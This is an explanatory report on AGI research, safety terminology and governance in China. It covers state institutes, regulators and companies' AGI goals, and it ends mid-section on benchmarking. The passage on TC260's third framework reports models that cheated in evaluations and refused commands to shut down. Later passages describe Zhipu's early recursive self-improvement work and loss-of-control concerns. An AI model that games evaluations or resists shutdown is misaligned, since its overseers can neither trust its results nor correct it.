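# Research on artificial general intelligence in China, its safety and its governance

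## What "AGI" and "safety" mean in Chinese sources, and who speaks for whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. In China, universities, companies and state-backed institutes such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) openly work towards it. Some of the scientists involved warn that it could escape human control. The government supports part of this research, regulates the resulting services, and now speaks of the same danger. In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

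Outside observers disagree about how much the Chinese state wants AGI and how much it worries about it. Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI has a second, weaker meaning, and one Chinese word means both "safety" and "security". Sources also differ in authority, but a sentence from a five-year plan and a professor's remark on television can look much alike in an English news report.

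### Narrow, general and strong AI

Chinese researchers share no single definition of AGI. Zeng Yi and Sun Kang give a clear scale in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, which reports their survey of 1,032 people in China. Most respondents thought strong AI was both possible and dangerous. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun is a research fellow. They ran the survey from May to July 2021 and defined their terms in advance.

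Narrow AI, the lowest level on the scale, completes specific tasks and cannot extend itself to others. Autonomous AI can adapt to challenges from its environment. Zeng and Sun grade its autonomy by comparison with animals, for example a fruit fly or a rat, though they also allow for autonomous AI that resembles no animal. AGI is human-level autonomous AI, which can complete every task that people can and equals them in all aspects of intelligence. Superintelligence is AGI that has surpassed people in all those aspects. Strong AI means either AGI or superintelligence.

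A model that outdid every expert at mathematics and programming but could not manage a household would not meet this standard. Zeng and Sun define "strong AI" by ability alone, whereas philosophers writing in English often use the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind.

### Two readings of tongyong rengong zhineng

The usual Chinese term for AGI is tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能). Rengong zhineng means "artificial intelligence", and tongyong means "general" or "general-purpose". Heide explains in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators write "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

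Writers in Chinese use the term in both a strong and a weak sense. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper on global AI governance by Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba, gives it in brackets as another name for "strong AI". In Taiwan, 黃's *歐盟發佈首份通用人工智慧實踐準則* (2025) uses the local form of the term for the "general-purpose AI" of the European Union's AI Act, a legal category that includes versatile models already on the market. The state-run newspaper Economic Daily uses a sense somewhere between the two. Its definition, which Heide quotes, is an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", and does not compare the system with people.

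The choice of translation changes the apparent meaning of a clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030, which reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an EU-funded translation, renders it as "exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, has "exploring pathways towards AGI development". A third possible translation is "explore ways to develop general-purpose AI". If the term is translated as "AGI", the government appears to be seeking a route to machines with human abilities, whereas "general-purpose AI" makes it appear to be backing better versions of the versatile models that Chinese companies already offer.

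The title of an English-language forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, relies on the strong reading, and a commenter replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation. Concordia AI's newsletter uses "AGI" but warns that the Chinese term need not have the connotations of the English one. The context gives some evidence that the drafters meant something beyond today's products, since the plan refers to exploring a path to it and deals separately with general-purpose large language models in the next sentence. This leaves open whether they were using human ability as the yardstick. The same ambiguity affects the debate over the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* dates the start of a commitment to AGI to that plan, but other analysts do not.

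In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for avoiding the English term "AGI". They object that its usual definitions, and tests such as the Turing Test, take human cognition as the standard, which then gets mixed up with notions of emotion, consciousness and morality. This, they argue, can lead developers to aim for more than they need, or to ignore research in countries such as China that are less attached to the human model.

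Hannas and colleagues thought the Chinese term avoided the problem. In English, "general" modifies "intelligence" and suggests human general intelligence, whereas in Chinese it modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole and describes AI with a wide range of abilities. They examined hundreds of Chinese documents and found that the term fitted a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, match or exceed human intelligence. They settled on "general AI" and treated it as a synonym for "advanced AI".

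Their evidence from usage is stronger than their argument from word order. Grammar reveals little about what a laboratory is trying to build, and they concede that China may have adopted the word order without thinking about it. They also later returned to a definition based on human ability. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written three years later by largely the same team, kept the term "general artificial intelligence" but defined it as a state in which computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks, which is roughly what English speakers mean by AGI.

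CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* is a translated interview with Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI. The translator chose the term "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, and seldom AI that resembles human cognition. That is a sensible default, but it can mislead in Zhu's case, because he recommends modelling human cognition as one route to the goal. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he presents a simulated child, Tongtong, as the first AGI agent. Tongtong began in a small room with toys and moved on to a family, a kindergarten and a town.

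### One word for safety and security

Chinese computer scientists have long used *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security, which causes a similar difficulty. Engineers writing in English distinguish the two by the source of the harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a definition in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges an obstacle because its software has limits is a safety problem, while a car whose software an attacker has altered is a security problem.

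Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, argues that using anquan for both safety and security can weaken a technical review. Suppose a carmaker claims that it has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change a threshold in the car's perception system, and the claim would no longer hold. If the review papers describe everything as an anquan problem, reviewers may check only the list of hazards and not ask how the company protects its updates. Zhao proposes that scholars keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保) for security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards alone. Zhao says the strongest objection is that the old usage is already fixed in law, standards and textbooks.

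English versions of Chinese documents translate anquan as "safety", "security" or both. In September 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published a guide to AI risks under the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Two days later China Daily (2024) described it as a framework on AI "security". The English title of a set of industry commitments from July 2025 uses both words, "Security and Safety", where the Chinese title in ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) has anquan once.

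In Chinese AI policy, "safety" may cover content safety, cybersecurity or loss of control. Content safety means keeping a model's output within legal, political and moral limits set by the state. According to China Media Project, a March 2025 standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

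Cybersecurity means protecting models, data and networks from attack, theft and tampering. AI has broadened this meaning too. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the state research academy CAICT, distinguishes AI anquan from traditional network and data security, on the ground that AI risks take more varied forms, testing is harder and defences are still exploratory.

Loss of control means AI acting outside effective human oversight, from a misbehaving agent to a system that seeks power. This sense has become more prominent in official guidance. China Daily reported a commentary by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, on the second version of TC260's framework. Hong explained a newly added principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern about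 loss of control in a new Chinese standards roadmap.

A single document may mix all of these. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 issued the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the framework covers risks ranging from illegal content and "cognitive warfare" to cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused commands to shut down. The drafters also counted supply cuts caused by foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI. The number of times a Chinese plan uses the word anquan is therefore poor evidence of concern about runaway machines, and the specific risks that follow the word are better evidence.

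### The bodies that recur

The Communist Party sets the general direction, and its Politburo, a group of 24 senior officials from the Party, the state and the army, sometimes takes up AI directly. The State Council is the government's executive branch. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, of August 2025, sets out AI Plus, the national programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. The National People's Congress, the legislature, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, as Janes reported.

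The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules. The CAC also has a Party identity, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) lists it as a co-author under that name. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration but works under the CAC's guidance.

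The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, has a say over computing infrastructure and data. Their work overlaps, and they often issue documents together. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* mentions guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad and led its delegation to the 2024 AI dialogue with the United States, which also included people from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT.

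Three kinds of organisation below the ministries do the research. State-backed institutes, which central or local government founded or funds, include BIGAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Universities such as Tsinghua and Peking University train many of the researchers and share some leaders with the institutes. Companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu build most of the models that people use.

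These groups overlap. Zhu Songchun runs BIGAI, heads an AI institute at Peking University and sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body to the state. Companies also help write the rules they must follow. China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 signatories of a 2024 industry safety pledge had contributed to the CAC's standard on generative AI. A company's signature on such a pledge may therefore reflect its own view, compliance with the regulator, or both.

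### How much weight a document carries

The table ranks the main kinds of source by their value as evidence of what the state intends or requires. The ranking is rough and has important exceptions.

| Kind of source | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | Party leadership and government draft it; the National People's Congress adopts it | Steers budgets, officials' incentives and later rules |
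| Binding regulation | State Council, CAC or ministries | Companies must obey |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Companies must meet its technical requirements |
| Voluntary framework | TC260 and similar bodies | Advice, often a preview of later standards |
| Party journal article | Party editors, with an official or scholar as author | Indicates acceptable thinking |
| Speech | Leader, minister or spokesperson | Depends on the speaker |
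| Scientist's remark | The individual | Personal opinion |

The 2017 AI plan heads the table because of its political authority rather than its legal force. In it, the State Council set the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the law firm Morrison Foerster lists the plan among non-mandatory guidance. China Justice Observer ranks legal instruments from the constitution down through laws and State Council regulations to the rules of ministries and local governments. Most important policy announcements fall outside this ranking. Cui, a legal scholar, finds that virtually all of them are informal policy documents, which readers mistake for regulations.

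A Chinese regulation's title does not reliably show its rank, because "provisions" and "measures" may come from the State Council or from a single ministry. The Library of Congress (2014) therefore advises researchers to check who issued a document before judging its rank. China also has no single AI law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, regulators have written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content and other uses as each came along.

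A voluntary standard can be close to mandatory in practice. Compulsory Chinese national standards have the prefix GB and recommended ones GB/T, and the CAC's standard on generative AI is a recommended one. But developers must file a model with the CAC before launching it to the public, and the CAC expects the model to meet the standard. TC260's framework is further from enforcement, although according to OhmyNews its contents pass into national standards, then industry rules, then company practice.

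Speeches vary most in authority. Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and wording close to his on risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response reappeared in the five-year plan a year later. A speech like that outranks most documents in the table. A spokesperson's answer to a journalist, like Guo's in September 2026, is evidence of the government's diplomatic position but creates no duty for any company. Delegates to the annual political meetings can propose almost anything. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned at the 2026 meetings that AI could escape human control, but his warning did not commit the government to any action.

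Individual scientists are the least reliable guide to policy, though they often give the best account of what a laboratory is doing. Company executives' remarks about AGI call for the same caution because, as Geopolitechs points out, they frequently reflect personal views in firms that have no common definition of the term. When Zhu Songchun told the state broadcaster CGTN that most company people who talk about AGI use the word to raise money, he was speaking as a researcher with a rival approach to promote, not giving Beijing's opinion of its own AI companies.

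## State-backed institutes and their routes to AGI

Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI, and the state funds several approaches at once. Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI, has named three: training large models on large amounts of data, training agents by trial and error in a real or simulated environment, and emulating the brain. Hannas and colleagues recorded his view in their 2025 study of Chinese criticisms of language models. Each approach has an institute best known for it, but the division is loose, and by 2026 even the institutes of scientists sceptical of large models were using them.

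### BIGAI and "small data, big tasks"

BIGAI trains agents in simulated homes and towns. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, no other Chinese laboratory had so openly made AGI its sole mission. Zhu Songchun founded it in September 2020, when he returned to China after 28 years in the United States, the last 18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Beijing city government and the science and education ministries backed him. CSET reported that he had recruited about 30 leading scientists from American and British research universities. In presentations to state bodies, Zhu had compared the project's importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

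BIGAI has since become the centre of a network. Its July 2026 brochure lists special undergraduate classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities, a joint doctoral programme with other universities, a national key laboratory shared with Peking University, and spin-off companies that make robot software, chips and touch sensors.

Zhu developed his method before the institute was founded, with colleagues at UCLA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among them Yixin Zhu, the first author of their paper. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) criticised "big data for small tasks", the practice of training a system on huge numbers of labelled examples to do one narrow job, such as naming the objects in a photograph. It argued instead for a single system that could handle many tasks after little training.

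Zhu and colleagues begin their argument with the information that people infer from a picture but that its pixels do not contain. One of their examples shows a kettle, an upturned ketchup bottle and a dog on a glass table. A viewer knows that water is about to come out of the kettle, and that somebody turned the bottle over so that gravity would pull the ketchup down. The glass is hard to see, but the viewer can infer that the table is there because the dog would otherwise be floating. The researchers sorted such knowledge into five categories: causality, physics, functionality (what an object is for), intent (what other people are trying to do) and utility (why someone prefers one outcome to another).

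Such an agent would first turn an image into a three-dimensional model of the scene, with a structured description of the objects and their changeable states, such as whether a cup is empty. It would then infer what it cannot see by working out which hidden facts would make the scene physically possible and the people's behaviour sensible. It could then predict what happens next and choose an action. It would need less data because it could reuse what it already knows. For example, an agent that understands pouring and support should not need thousands of pictures of jugs before it can use an unfamiliar one.

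A large language model acquires knowledge differently. Its developers train it on trillions of words and fragments of words, adjusting billions of parameters until it predicts the next fragment well. Anything it learns about kettles or intentions is a by-product. Critics now apply the old slogan to these models too, but the "small task" they mean is next-word prediction, which changes the slogan's meaning. The classifiers of 2020 could do only the job they were trained for, whereas a language model trained to predict the next word can also translate, write programs and answer examination questions.

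BIGAI's later designs add a source of motivation. The agent's U system holds what it knows about the physical and social world. Its V system, which holds its values, drives the U system, so the agent finds its own tasks instead of waiting for instructions. BIGAI says that Tongtong, the simulated child it built to this design, has reached the level of a five- or six-year-old after many comparative tests, but gives no scores with the claim.

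Published results from its simulator are more modest. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training environment with 115 indoor scenes and a continuous virtual city. In one test, an agent had to find and clear paper balls scattered through several furnished rooms. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, while human players succeeded every time and needed fewer steps. The agent kept bumping into furniture, got stuck in narrow spaces and had trouble moving from room to room. The result is weak evidence for or against Zhu's theory, because the agent used a standard trial-and-error learning method, was given only a map of the two metres or so around it, and had no model of causes or other minds. It does show that a simple chore was still difficult for a conventional learning agent in late 2025.

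Other recent work covers separate parts of the programme. In January 2026 a team led by BIGAI announced TongGeometry, which outperformed Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry at mathematical reasoning. *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry* (2026) calls it an AGI system, though a program that does only geometry fails BIGAI's own criteria. In March the institute released OmniXtreme, a single control program that lets humanoid robots do backflips and martial arts kicks, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). BIGAI's "Tong Brain" software is meant to provide the perception and decision-making that such a robot also needs. Many of the applications that BIGAI advertises are further from AGI, such as a learning service for 1.48 million China Telecom users and a system that listens for leaks in aluminium works.

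### The Tong Test

BIGAI also wants to define how to recognise AGI. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), including Zhu, argue that an examiner should watch an agent act in a simulated world with physical objects and other people. They list five features to look for: an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to set its own tasks, values that match people's, an understanding of causes, and embodiment (acting through a real or virtual body).

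They define a task as a pair of sets of states, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each set contains all the states of the world that count as equivalent for the purpose:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, for i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a state, each f_i measures one feature of it, such as the distance between two objects, and t_i is the required value. "Fill the cup" therefore means moving from any state where the cup is empty to any state where it is full, regardless of where the chairs are. A feature can also be social, such as what another agent believes about where the cup is, so the same notation covers cooperation. A computer can generate unlimited new tasks by varying the objects, states and actions.

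The test grades five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) as well as values. Each of the six has five levels, so an agent's result is a list of six numbers. Clearing a table might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in movement. To grade values, the examiner watches what the agent does without being given a task, such as whether it moves a cup away from the edge of a table.

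Peng and colleagues ruled out GPT-type models on these criteria because the models dealt only in language and did not generate their own goals. This conclusion follows largely from the definition. If AGI must act in a physical or simulated world, a text-only system cannot qualify, however well it reasons. Their argument for requiring unlimited tasks is also weaker than it looks. They argue that if N tasks are not enough for generality, N + 1 cannot be enough either, but by that reasoning no finite test could establish generality. They accept that testers would have to use a sample of tasks.

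The paper contains no results for any AI system. The NESS (2023), a sceptics' website, pointed out that the paper lists features of AGI but does not provide an operational test. Scores could also be hard to interpret, because the platform would supply any ability a model lacks from a built-in library, which might partly account for a good result. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, said in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standard environments of this kind are useful for trying out unfinished systems. He would not treat them as measuring instruments, because general intelligence has no precise definition as temperature does.

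### Brain-inspired research at the Institute of Automation

BIGAI borrows mainly from the study of how children think, while researchers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) look more closely at the brain. The institute was founded in 1956 and belongs to the state's main scientific academy. Xu Bo directs it, and Zeng Yi, co-author of the survey on strong AI, leads its laboratory for brain-inspired cognitive intelligence.

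State interest in this route predates the current enthusiasm for AI. Hannas and Chang trace Chinese efforts to join neuroscience and AI back to at least 1999. The national science plan of 2006 listed brain science and cognition among its top priorities, nine years before a ministry notice first mentioned AI.

Zeng's team builds on spiking neural networks. In an ordinary network, every artificial neuron passes a number to the next layer, and training corrects the connections by working backwards from each error through all the layers. A spiking neuron sends a brief pulse only when its inputs add up to a threshold, so the timing of pulses carries information. This allows learning to be local, with a connection growing stronger when the neuron on one side regularly fires just before the neuron on the other. Xu and the neuroscientist Pu Muming think that rules like this could improve or replace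 the usual training method, which needs a lot of computation. They also point out that today's networks lack the brain's many cell types, selective wiring and specialised modules.

The work has produced papers in good journals. In 2023, Zhang Tielin and Xu published an algorithm that reduces "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In the same year, Zhao Zhuoya and Zeng described a spiking network that modelled the mental states of other agents, which improved cooperation and competition. Each addresses one known weakness of neural networks, and neither is a general system. CASIA also pursues approaches that are not based on the brain, including Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data.

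### Large models in Beijing and Shanghai

The Beijing city government and the science ministry support BAAI, a non-profit institute founded in 2018. Huang chairs its board and Wang Zhongyuan is its president, according to a June 2026 conference announcement on Barchart. Tang Jie, a leading figure at the institute, also founded the model company Zhipu.

The institute built its reputation on large models but now says size is becoming less important. Zhang (2026), writing for the technology site TMTPost, reported its forecast that the focus of AI would shift from bigger models to "world models", which represent causality, space and time. A language model predicts the next piece of text, whereas a world model predicts what will happen next in a scene, such as where a pushed cup will land.

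BAAI's own releases fit the forecast. BestHub, a site for developers, listed several from BAAI's June 2026 conference. Emu 3.5 extends next-token prediction from text to images and video. Physis-v0.1 predicts the next physical state in more than 50 kinds of complex scenarios. Brainμ 1.0 converts recordings of brain activity into the same kind of units as words and pictures. It is a large model trained on data about brains and has little in common with CASIA's spiking networks.

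BAAI also released four agents at the conference, presenting them as practical tools. China Securities Journal (2026) reported that one of them, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, reads MRI scans of the heart, and that Wang said it was as accurate as the hospital's best specialists. Another, AREX, helps with scientific research, from reviewing the literature to writing the paper.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, has a similar role in Shanghai, China's other main centre of AI research. It builds the Intern family of open-weight models and works on safety. Its director and chief scientist, Zhou Bowen, ties AGI closely to scientific discovery. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), this link was the theme of a session at the July 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where Zhou held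 a public discussion with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

### Wuhan's platform and social simulator

Two of these research groups have taken their work to Wuhan, an industrial city about 700 miles from Beijing. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as a test bed for an alternative route to AGI, in which AI learns from contact with a working economy and society.

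CASIA came first, joining Huawei and a local high-tech development zone in May 2021 to announce a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". A computing centre opened the same month to host the Zidong Taichu model, and in December CASIA set up an institute, Wuhan AI Research, with plans for 200 researchers. By September 2024 the computing centre reportedly served 300 companies. Version 3.0 of the model, which its developers say has 100 billion parameters, came out that autumn.

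Zhu's group arrived in November 2022, when Peking University opened an AI institute in the same zone with Zhu as chief scientist. Its main project is a "large-scale social simulator". The developers fill a three-dimensional virtual city with artificial agents, give them needs and values, add data about real people and public services, and observe how the agents' individual behaviour combines. Officials could in principle test a policy on the simulated population before applying it to the real one. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and listed monitoring population flows among its uses. In March 2025 Chen Shuo of BIGAI spoke of a virtual society of millions. BIGAI's 2026 brochure includes a scale that runs up to ten billion agents, the level at which BIGAI hopes to model the evolution of civilisation.

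Hannas, Chang and Chou argue that the system is meant to govern people and grow more intelligent by doing so, and that Beijing will extend it to other cities if it works. They have good evidence that the simulator exists and is intended for social control. They have much less evidence that it is producing AGI, and most of it is what the developers say they hope for. Serving 300 companies is ordinary cloud computing unless a model learns something general from them. They also cite a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state backing, but in the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents and does not name the Wuhan project.

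### CSET's count of precursor papers

Institutes have reason to exaggerate their ambitions, so CSET's analysts looked for evidence in the scientific literature. Their study, *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), draws on 850 papers by scientists in China, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

The analysts began with a dozen topics that they considered steps towards AGI, including reasoning, memory, embodiment, perception and brain-like hardware. They searched in Chinese and English and found about 500 papers. Each paper received two points if their subject expert thought it significant, and one point each for a well-ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. For papers with at least three points, the analysts looked for other work by the same authors, which added about 130 more. After some pruning they had 506. Further searches covering conference proceedings, institute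 websites and scientists known from earlier CSET work raised the total to 850.

CSET found papers on every topic, by more than 2,000 authors. Peking University had 153, CASIA 152, Tsinghua 139 and BIGAI, then only a few years old, 39. CSET concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI were genuine and that Beijing was the main centre of this work.

Beijing clearly leads, but the size of its lead is uncertain. CSET credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. That figure is exactly the sum of their separate totals, and many of these researchers hold posts at two of the institutions, so a joint paper can be counted twice. CSET was also reassured that 17 of the 20 organisations it had earlier identified as working on AGI appeared in the collection, with far more papers than average. Some of this was inevitable because the analysts had searched institute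 websites and the names of scientists they already knew.

A count of this kind can show that a country has people with relevant skills, and where they work, but it is poor evidence of intent. A paper on robot navigation counts as a "precursor" whether or not its author is pursuing AGI. The 61 papers that discuss AGI itself without addressing one of the listed problems are better evidence. The collection cannot show what share of Chinese research goes towards AGI, because the analysts deliberately left out thousands of routine papers. It also cannot show whether China is ahead of other countries, because they did not count other countries' work. The analysts acknowledged that secret research would not appear and that imitating human cognition might not be the fastest route to AGI. They did not focus particularly on large language models, and their main search ended in 2022, just as those models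 were becoming widely used.

### Chinese criticisms of language models

Many of the scientists in CSET's collection doubted that language models would lead to AGI, and some thought them a dead end. Zhu compared China's progress with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon, and said the models lacked causal and mathematical reasoning. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, did not believe adding parameters would ever produce true intelligence. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that the models use too much data and computing power, lose old skills and do not detect their own errors.

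Others thought language models were useful but insufficient. Tang expected further gains from scale but wanted models to have some contact with the physical world. Huang held a similar view, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, proposed combining language models with explicit knowledge of physics. Tang's doubts are perhaps the most persuasive, since he had a company selling language models.

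Hannas and colleagues checked whether the critics' research matched what they said. They gathered 78 papers, rejected 15 and highlighted 24 that tackled problems such as weak reasoning, invented facts and the lack of a body. Several of the critics were among the authors, which suggests that their criticism was sincere.

The complaint about mathematics has held up least well. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from next-word prediction. In July, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems. Li could still reply that more parameters were not enough, because much of the improvement came from further training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developers reinforce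 the methods that work.

Zheng's objections have held up better. Leading models still produce false statements that sound confident, and training them still takes enormous amounts of data and electricity. They also do not keep learning from experience as a person does, though developers partly make up for this with external memory. The objection about autonomy holds only in part, because agents based on language models now carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, though usually toward a goal that somebody has given them. The critics' strongest argument still concerns the physical world, because success with text and code has not yet led to robots of comparable ability.

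The critics' own institutes have meanwhile moved closer to the methods they criticised. Language models help control the background characters in BIGAI's simulator. BIGAI's list of 2026 papers includes one on an agent that learned to operate computer screens from web tutorials, a source that is difficult to class as small data. BAAI's Emu 3.5 applies next-token prediction, the method in dispute, to pictures and video.

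Hannas and colleagues suggested that China's wider range of approaches might give it an advantage in reaching AGI, much as early state investment helped it dominate solar panel manufacturing. That could still happen, but the brain-inspired and embodied routes have yet to produce a general system that rivals the leading language models. China's strongest systems in 2026 are also language models, built by companies.

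## Companies that aim at AGI, and how far behind the frontier they are

Several companies that build China's leading models name AGI as their goal, and Alibaba and Zhipu name superintelligence as a further goal. Founders and chief executives made most of these statements in interviews, speeches and letters to staff.

### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He said this was why it designed new model architectures, when copying Meta's would have been enough for building applications. Yang Zhilin has said that he founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, to build foundation models that would lead to AGI. One of his milestones was a system that could keep improving without human input.

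Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty in a speech at the company's cloud-computing conference in September 2025. He said it was only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu expected three stages, in which AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, then improve itself using data from the physical world.

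It is less clear whether Tencent aims at AGI. Its principal AI researcher, Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI, spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, but his appearance there does not commit Tencent to the goal. Yang and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also spoke. In the extracts that open ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao talks about chips, business customers and Chinese researchers' reluctance to take risks.

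Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has set out its aims in the most detail. In a message to staff on 11 July 2026, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn published in full, its founder, Tang Jie, defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence. He accepts only one test of it, the ability to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This is a much higher bar than the usual definition of AGI, which is matching a capable person at most tasks, and it overlaps with what Zeng and Sun call superintelligence.

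Tang names three abilities that AI must acquire on the way. It must carry out tasks that last weeks, months or years, work around the clock in groups of unsupervised agents, and learn to improve itself by writing its own code, producing its own data and running its own training. Tang expects self-awareness, emotion, consciousness and finally superintelligence to follow. Under a two-year plan called "Touch High", Zhipu will put this research ahead of short-term income from applications. The letter also promises "extreme" safety governance, including resources on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, to study how models reach their decisions.

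The timing of Tang's letter calls for some caution, because such letters are also aimed at investors. Zhipu's shares had risen about tenfold in six months, and early investors had just become free to sell. A day before the letter, Yan Junjie, the chief executive of Zhipu's rival MiniMax, told staff that he would take no salary until the company reached AGI. National Business Daily noted that both companies faced a stock market test as restrictions on selling their shares expired.

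### Zhipu's "smallest loop"

Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September 2026 and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion yuan, for recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). The company plans to have its models generate and filter training data, turn real tasks into training exercises, and improve the software that trains and runs them.

Tang reported progress on the last of these a week later. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) attributed the news to his post on X and a company technical blog. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists". An agent running on the GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of deploying a sibling model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese chips. In two weeks, the system's throughput (how much text it can process in a given time) roughly tripled. Yicai gave the gain as 3.2 times.

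Tang thought the method mattered more than the gain. The agent could write code well enough, but it often could not tell why a change had made things worse. A test of the whole system took hours and might show only that throughput had fallen by 20%. Zhipu's engineers therefore built small, quick checks that the agent could run itself to see whether a calculation was correct, what was taking the time and which option was faster under given conditions. With these, the agent found code that repeated the same calculation four times and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast. It also found that a step for moving data was holding up other work, and cut that step's share of the running time from over 30% to under 1%.

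These changes let the model run on less computing power, which frees chips for other uses, but they did not make it more capable. Full recursive self-improvement requires an AI to do the research that produces a better successor, which then does the same. Zhipu hopes to get there by turning engineering tasks that can be checked automatically into training exercises for the next model. For now, people still set the goals, build the checks and review every risky change.

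Other developers besides Zhipu use models this way. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers had all said that their models were speeding up their own research. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reported that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

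### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find when an American model first reached that score. Most of these comparisons cover open-weight models, because the leading Chinese companies publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly do not.

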